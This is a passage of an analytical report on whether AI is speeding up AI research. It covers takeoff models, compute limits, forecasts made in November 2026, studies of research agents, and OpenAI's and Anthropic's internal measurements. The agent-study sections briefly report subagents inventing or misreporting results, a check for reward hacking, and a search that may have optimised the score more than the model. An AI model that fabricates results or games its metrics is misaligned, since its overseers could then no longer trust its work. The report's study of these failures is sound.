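Amdahl's law limits how much the first stage, faster coding, can speed up research on its own. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time, and planning, running and interpreting experiments takes the other 60%. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, research becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast.

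Research taste affects the other 60%, because a researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same discovery. If AI also halved the number of experiments, that part would shrink from 0.6 to 0.3 and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.56 to 2.9. In this example, a twofold improvement in taste adds far more than any further improvement in coding could.

Forecasters therefore need to estimate how quickly taste will improve, but they have very little evidence to base this on. In the group's model, a human researcher three standard deviations above the median is about 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher, and the same relationship extends to AI. A system nine standard deviations above the median would then be about 50 times as good (3.7³). No human is anywhere near that level, so nobody can check whether the relationship still holds there, and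 the best possible choice of experiment may be only five times as good as a typical one.

Contest scores help little here, because cheap attempts let an agent such as ALE-Agent make up for poor choices.

### Whether computing power sets a limit

The main economic objection to a rapid takeoff is that experiments need chips, which a company can't copy the way it copies software. So a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same machines.

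How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computation. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like

speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is the amount of research labour and C the amount of compute, both relative to today, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. With ρ at 0.5, research becomes about 30 times as fast. With ρ at −1, it becomes 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labour could push it past 2.

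The available data don't settle which case is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two versions of such a model to data from four AI companies. The simpler version implies that labour can replace compute, but the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier models implies that it can't.

Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. An Astral Codex Ten passage, reproduced on a wiki page titled *AI 2027*, attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms. If AI sped up that half tenfold and the contribution from new hardware stayed the same, total progress would be about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). One objection is that finding better algorithms also takes experiments. According to the passage, this is partly right, but intelligence can still speed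 up research when compute is fixed. A good researcher can, for example, learn more from a small experiment or stop a failing one early. This makes a complete standstill unlikely, but it doesn't establish anything close to a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has asked under what conditions the process would sustain itself. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), he argues that agents will do best where they can test ideas cheaply, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. Pre-training, the initial training on vast amounts of text, is harder for them because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive, so it may need deep human thought. This matches the results from AlphaEvolve and ALE-Agent.

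In his model, agent-led research becomes self-sustaining if each generation of AI, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous generation did. Suppose the first generation adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later gain is 80% of the one before, the total levels off at 50 points, but at 120% it grows without limit. A large early speed-up could lead to either outcome, so a forecaster needs to know whether the gains are growing. Easy improvements could easily run out before research becomes self-sustaining, since agents would find them early.

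By July 2026 Cunningham and eight other economists had written a fuller paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A note by two of them, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes it as a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The economists wanted to know whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years. Their work gives critics and forecasters a common way to state their disagreement, but such models only show what follows from an assumed rate of return, which someone still has to measure inside AI companies.

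### The forecast of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median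 had been about 2030.

They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
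| Keeping only runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate based on those figures. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. METR estimated a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

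The February date also relies on the model's most extreme settings. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, so few runs match it. Keeping only those runs is right if the model was sound and its settings were wrong, but if the model itself was wrong, they may predict no better than the rejected ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach firm conclusions.

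METR's estimate also comes partly from benchmark scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind the estimate may exaggerate improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The new forecast therefore still relies on benchmark scores, but it uses them to estimate how fast models are improving, whereas the 2025 forecast used them to estimate what models could do.

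METR saw no evidence that compute would be a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the evidence most relevant to the economists' objection. Mowshowitz takes the risk of a rapid takeoff very seriously, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

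Records of real work test more directly whether the coding trend carries over. Naam argues that it doesn't, because between June and October 2026 the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a milder estimate, with a horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies that is a half to a third of the horizon on METR's suite. It reports no sign that this gap is growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's suite.

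These two accounts lead to very different dates. If the horizon on real work stays a factor of three behind, it reaches any given length about six months later, assuming it doubles every four months. If it doubles every eight months, the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year take 56 months, and the date moves from September 2028 to January 2031. Five months of data from one company are not enough to establish the slower rate, especially since companies give AI different tasks as the models improve.

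## AI agents given open-ended research questions

Forecasts of automated research depend on how well AI systems handle questions without a scorer. Two studies from the summer of 2026 mainly used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the agents did the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected both resulting papers. In the other, the agents had scores to improve, and their methods beat experienced researchers' ideas. Since both studies used mainly the same model, most of the contrast must come from how they were set up.

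### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training, and the reviewers knew the problems extremely well.

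The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

The "TabPFN" question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. For example, a hospital might use such a model to predict which patients will have to return, and then start admitting older patients. The predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes arrive months later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when a change is harmless, such as a switch from pounds to kilograms. The alarm also had to use something specific to how these models work.

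Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credit, and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and could request reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did the rest unaided, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went better than most of them had predicted.

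### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the TabPFN paper received a 1 (strong reject) and the Personas paper a 2 (reject).

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful warning, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that these signals don't work. But he called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failures can't rule out every other signal.

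The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial shifts the agent had created, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60 on real shifts, where the agent didn't compare it with the published methods. The agent had also written its own version of one of those methods, although the original code was public, so the alarm may have beaten a weaker copy. Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated earlier work.

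The Personas agent picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. This is nearly circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not its behaviour has changed in any deeper way. David Africa, the reviewer, noted that the results didn't hold when the agent expanded the set to ten traits. The agent also tried to show that traits affect harmful behaviour, but never got the model to behave harmfully, which Africa blamed largely on the agent's small training sets. The paper's main claim no longer held when the agent gave a rival method the same training budget.

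Both agents also gave up on their best ideas too early. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then spent the remaining days on its negative result. Both left more than half of their model budget unused, much as agents on PostTrainBench left time unused.

A researcher who drops every idea after one failed test will lose more good ideas when the experiments are small. If a quick test has only a 30% chance of showing that a good idea works, the researcher will discard 70% of the good ideas. Dropping an idea only after three independent tests have failed would reduce that to 34%.

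The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think AI systems may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research, in which case their reviews could help to train better research agents. But the AI reviewer might reject every paper, since the study included no good ones to test it on.

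The agents failed because they misjudged what to test and what the results meant, not because they were dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result.

### The check with GPT-5.6 Sol

A poor scaffold might have held the agents back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This agent found a real dataset with a natural shift, a clear improvement on the first run. It still ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and ended with a negative result.

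It managed its budget badly in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues reported no expert scores for this run, so it is weaker evidence than the two reviews, but it makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Claude alone was to blame. METR later found that models designed no useful evaluations, which also suggests that the weakness in judgement is not limited to this experiment.

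### Whether the reviewers were fair

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own paper, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. An ordinary reviewer wouldn't have been comparing the two. The core team also discloses that it is known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon.

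These biases could have lowered the scores, but they can't explain the main faults. The agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work. That is a mistake regardless of who points it out, and the agent's own AI reviewer had also objected to it.

Other studies have also found human experts hard to satisfy. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that turns research directions into complete papers, and reports 282 expert reviews of 140 of those papers. The experts considered some papers strong, but gave markedly lower ratings than the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool. In the shadow evaluations, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected.

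*MLReplicate* (2026) compared six automated research systems. Ten of their papers passed an automated review, and three experienced people then reviewed each one. These reviewers were also much more critical than the automated review. Some of this gap is expected, because papers that pass a noisy review do so partly by luck. *FARS* assessed its system's output more broadly, so its result is harder to dismiss.

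AI reviewers can still do well on papers by people. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes Sakana AI's AI Scientist, tested an automated reviewer on past submissions to another major conference and found that it agreed well with average human opinion. The difference may arise because people who present their papers carefully have usually done careful work, while an agent can produce a careful presentation without careful work. If so, a reviewer that does well on human papers will overrate machine-written ones.

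### Papers that passed peer review

A few AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, which avoids the bias of reviewers who know the author is a machine. The best-known is by the AI Scientist-v2, whose developers submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold. The Decoder reports that people supplied the topic and chose the most promising papers to submit, and that Sakana AI thought none of the three met the main conference's standard.

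Workshops typically accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at main conferences. At an acceptance rate of 65%, three average submissions would have a 96% chance of getting at least one accepted. One acceptance out of three therefore doesn't indicate unusual quality, although it shows that the system could produce a paper that reviewers took seriously.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. This is a higher standard, but Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. They add that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

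Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of anyone's research ability. The shadow evaluations benefit a good deal from reviewers who knew the question well.

### Ten problems with a score

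In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents a more clearly defined job, which was to retrain a small model so that it stopped misbehaving in a particular way. The ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent looked at earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in writing. Another model checked the code for rule violations, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

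For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so the agents can't succeed by specialising in one. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

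The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where much of the work took place. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models and, in nearly all cases, reduced misbehaviour in simulated conversations with an auditing tool. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on another well-specified problem, training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one.

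The choice of benchmarks contributed much to this success. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one test of resistance to hidden instructions, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2% of the gap on one related test and widened it by 12% on another. The people who chose several varied benchmarks had therefore prevented the agents from settling on methods that worked on only one test.

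Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a better model. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the simulated conversations, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two problems, so they treat this as an open question. The later part of the search may have mostly improved the score rather than the model.

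### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had published on the problem they addressed and had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

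The agents had a large advantage in this comparison because they could revise their methods after every score, while the researchers wrote theirs down without ever seeing a result. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers would probably have caught some of these failures if they had been able to run the code even once.

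The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, or about eight points with a standard deviation of three points. The results on unseen tests show that the improvements were real, but the measured margin over people is probably too large.

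In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic says the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed between 60% and 71% of the gap. Both used the same basic approach, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and differed mainly in the refinements.

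Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. They also say that researchers at leading companies might have done better, and that their findings may not apply to open-ended work.

They also ran an early test on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. This is direct evidence that agents can do useful work on a frontier model. But the agent was optimising specifically for that audit, while Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes.

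### What separates the two results

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the question | People | People |
| Feedback during the work | Written AI reviews and the agent's own tests | A score for each method |
| Attempts | A few main approaches per paper | About 150 scored methods per problem |
| Final judgement | Expert review of a paper | Benchmarks and simulated conversations |
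| Human comparison | None under the same conditions | Untested ideas from 28 researchers |

People supplied the research question in both studies, so having one to start from can't explain the difference. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that produced its own research questions for five complete papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop but rated their novelty low, and nobody calibrated those ratings against human decisions. In Chen and colleagues' study, giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, so a search with a good scorer may not depend much on its starting point.

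The number of attempts mattered mainly because each one had a score. At a steady pace, the agents tried at least 20 methods before they overtook the best human idea. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments, but fifteen verdicts of "weak reject" don't show whether the latest change was an improvement, so more attempts would help little.

Part of the gap comes from how the work is judged. Conference reviewers look for new ideas, while a benchmark gives a high score to any method that works. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, so experts might well have rejected a paper about the winner. Conversely, the TabPFN alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, so a scorer built from that data would have rated it a success.

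The most important difference is probably who designed the measurement, as the TabPFN example suggests. Chen and colleagues chose varied benchmarks, kept one hidden and blocked the easiest shortcuts before the agents started. The other agents had to decide for themselves what counted as evidence, and chose artificial shifts and word lists. When Chen and colleagues' own agents had only one benchmark to improve, they also found methods that failed elsewhere.

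This fits the contest results, where the organisers supply a trustworthy score. It also means that a model can do well when it has a scorer and still have poor research judgement.

### What remains open

Two rejected papers are a very small sample. If an agent had a fixed chance of success on each question, two failures would be compatible with any chance up to 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The reviews were severe enough to make a rate that high implausible, but the study can't show whether agents would succeed on one question in five or one in a hundred. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

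The study also had no human comparison under the same conditions. Main conferences reject most papers by people, and the original authors had months. A doctoral student with six days and the same budget might also have had a paper rejected, though perhaps for different reasons. Giving several researchers this task, and having experts review all the papers without knowing who wrote them, would show how far below people the agents are.

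The role of the scorer is easier to test. Researchers could give agents the TabPFN question again, this time with a hidden set of real shifts and a score for each attempt. If the agents found a good alarm, their main weakness would be designing the measurement, and if they still failed, it would be finding ideas. Experts could also review the best methods from Chen and colleagues' study as they would conference papers.

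Neither study shows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay about the shadow evaluations, argues that agents may bring rapid gains on tasks with clear measures, such as efficiency, without causing explosive progress overall. This view is reasonable, but it rests on the team's wider beliefs about bottlenecks, which an experiment with two papers couldn't test.

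Expert review may also become less reliable as agents improve. Nguyen and Africa found the faults in these papers partly because they had spent a long time on the same questions. A company that used agents on new questions would have no reviewer who already knew the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on hard-to-check problems could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

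## What AI companies measure in their own research

If programming scores are a good sign of AI research ability, research should have sped up at the companies that build the models as those scores rose steeply. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this in 2026. Most describe activity, such as how much code AI writes or how many tasks it completes. Only a few measure how fast the companies' models are improving.

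Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information" by companies. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction people give, so a system could meet it while failing often or needing a lot of help.

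OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much help agents need. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded on 70% of these tasks and 55% of the successes involved an intervention, they completed only about 32% of the tasks alone. A one-line correction and a completely new plan each count as an intervention in these figures.

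The classifier left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. This probably favours work with a clear result, such as fixing a program that crashes, over experiments whose value is known only weeks later. A measure that uses real research tasks can therefore still over-represent work that is easy to check.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record the same month, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. These figures don't show what the extra work achieved, since an agent may accomplish much more or much less in eight hours than a person would.

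The company's breakdown of what agents do is more informative. It uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text agents produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence while a program can take thousands of lines. But the result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

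### A 15-minute horizon on real tasks

Ramez Naam reads an OpenAI chart, probably the one that breaks down these success rates by task length, as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes on real research tasks through the first half of 2026. That is a sixteenth of the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. If he is right, success on clean tasks greatly overstates how reliably agents handle research work, and that reliability improved little over the half-year even as benchmark scores rose.

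The 15-minute figure is less precise than it looks. The curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5 is so shallow that doubling the length of a task near the 80% point lowers the success rate by only about seven percentage points. On a similar curve, if OpenAI's classifier wrongly marked successes as failures on seven of every hundred tasks, the measured horizon would be about half the true one. OpenAI also stated that success rates generally rose, which is hard to reconcile with a completely flat horizon unless the increases were small or came mostly on longer tasks.

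Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. Suppose researchers give agents only routine 15-minute jobs in January, and the agents succeed on 80% of them. By June the agents succeed on 90% of the routine jobs, so researchers add harder ones that would also take a person 15 minutes. If half the jobs are now hard and the agents succeed on 70% of those, the overall rate is still 80%. OpenAI says researchers started delegating higher-level and longer tasks during the year, so some of this probably happened.

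OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in, so the horizon for unaided work would be shorter than Naam's figure. Redwood Research estimates a smaller gap, with horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies a third to a half as long as those on METR's suite, but because of how OpenAI counts success, this estimate is not obviously better than Naam's. Naam's reading is good evidence of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, but weak evidence that agents stopped improving at real tasks.

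### What Claude does at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The company counts the lines in production that it can attribute to Claude, and it considers the figure conservative because its records have gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The share of lines Claude wrote gives little information about who decided what the code should do, because code can count as Claude's whether an engineer specified every detail or typed a vague sentence.

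Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more recent measure, the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to capture this difference. It rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

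Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

The rise from 1% to 26% looks more abrupt than the underlying change may have been, because the index counts only work above a fixed level. If the levels of different tasks follow a bell curve of constant width, the August figures imply an average level of about 3.7, and the 1% share in February implies an average of about 2.8. The typical task would then have moved up by slightly less than one level in six months, which is a large change but very different from a 26-fold increase in what Claude can do.

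Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. These ratings might be too high for work done by a similar model, or might treat a confident message about an agent's results as evidence that the agent led the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the bias stayed constant, the upward trend would still be informative. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large the bias is.

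Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models only the work before each detour and asked each model for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

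The researchers had chosen badly at all 129 of these moments, which made their choices easier to improve on. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in five, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better at about 29% of all decisions. It could be useful for catching some mistakes, but following it at every step would usually make the research worse. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign that judgement is improving, though with only 129 moments it is just slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

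### Why the pace has risen less than the code

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Zvi reports the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These findings at first seem hard to reconcile with a model that writes 80% of the code and leads a quarter of the research work.

A hypothetical project shows how all three can be true. Suppose it used to take 100 hours of human work and 50 hours of waiting for training runs. In line with the August index, AI now leads 26 hours of the work, collaborates on 64 and contributes little to the other 10. Supervising the work AI leads takes people a tenth of the time they used to spend doing it, the collaborative work takes 60% of the time it used to, and the rest takes as long as before. The human work falls from 100 hours to 51, but the waiting stays the same,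 so the project takes 101 hours instead of 150. That is about 1.5 times as fast, even if Claude writes nearly all the code.

Some of the time saved on writing code goes into checking it. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as engineers produce more code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

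An argument by METR's Thomas Kwa, who was giving his own opinion and says others at METR disagree, helps to explain why. He considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose each takes half of an engineer's time. If coding became instant, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. She could merge eight times as much code only if the other work had originally taken no more than an eighth of her time.

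Few engineers spend so little time on design, discussion and review. More likely, much of the additional code is worth less per line than the old code. Anthropic gives examples of work that people would otherwise not have done, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred clean-up. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable, but they don't show that Anthropic developed its next model four years sooner.

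The wording of the September finding also matters. METR later attributed only about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, so the rate of progress could nearly double while AI's contribution stayed below a doubling. A company also needs many months of results to call a doubling "sustained", because one unusually good model can temporarily raise the measured rate.

### What happens to other developers

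The companies' surveys suggest much larger gains. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR had tested such impressions in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

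The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed, because the developers used tools from early 2025, but their misjudgement of the effect is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their fourfold gain by the same proportion, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies, since people may judge a large benefit more accurately than a small loss.

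METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) treats its newer data on developers as part of its work on the acceleration of AI research. In the follow-up trial, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because many developers withheld tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI saved 60% of the time on those tasks and 10% on the rest, the trial would detect only the 10%. Randomised trials are the best way to separate real gains from imagined ones, but they become harder to run as developers depend more on AI.

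A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%. If coding had become 2.8 times as fast and nothing else had changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding made up about 36% of the work of producing a release. Alternatively, much of the added activity may have contributed little. Each release could also contain more improvements than before, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

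In AI research, the closest equivalent of a release is a method good enough to go into the next model. The study didn't measure the output of such methods, but it gives a reason to expect research output to rise by much less than the amount of code. It is also some of the best evidence against using coding activity to measure progress, because it tracks coding work through to an outcome that matters to users.

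### How safety frameworks use the tests

AI companies' safety frameworks set out when a model's abilities require stronger precautions. For AI research ability, they generally define the thresholds by the model's effect on research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold is to produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

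A company can't observe such effects before it has used a model, so it relies on tests. OpenAI has asked models to reproduce code changes that its own engineers made, and to replicate published research. Anthropic's tests include its training-code task. As with METR's time horizon, a low score can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it.

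Once models pass nearly all the tests, a company that wants to show its models are below the threshold needs other evidence. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

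That is a serious objection to relying only on tests of researcher-level ability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening, or whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research.

One proposal is for companies to track more direct signs that AI is doing research work, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. If a company used to spend $60 on computing for every $40 on salaries, and now spends $80 for every $20, AI may be taking over some of the work. But rising chip prices or larger training runs would have the same effect, so this measure also needs to be read alongside others.

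### Measuring the pace directly

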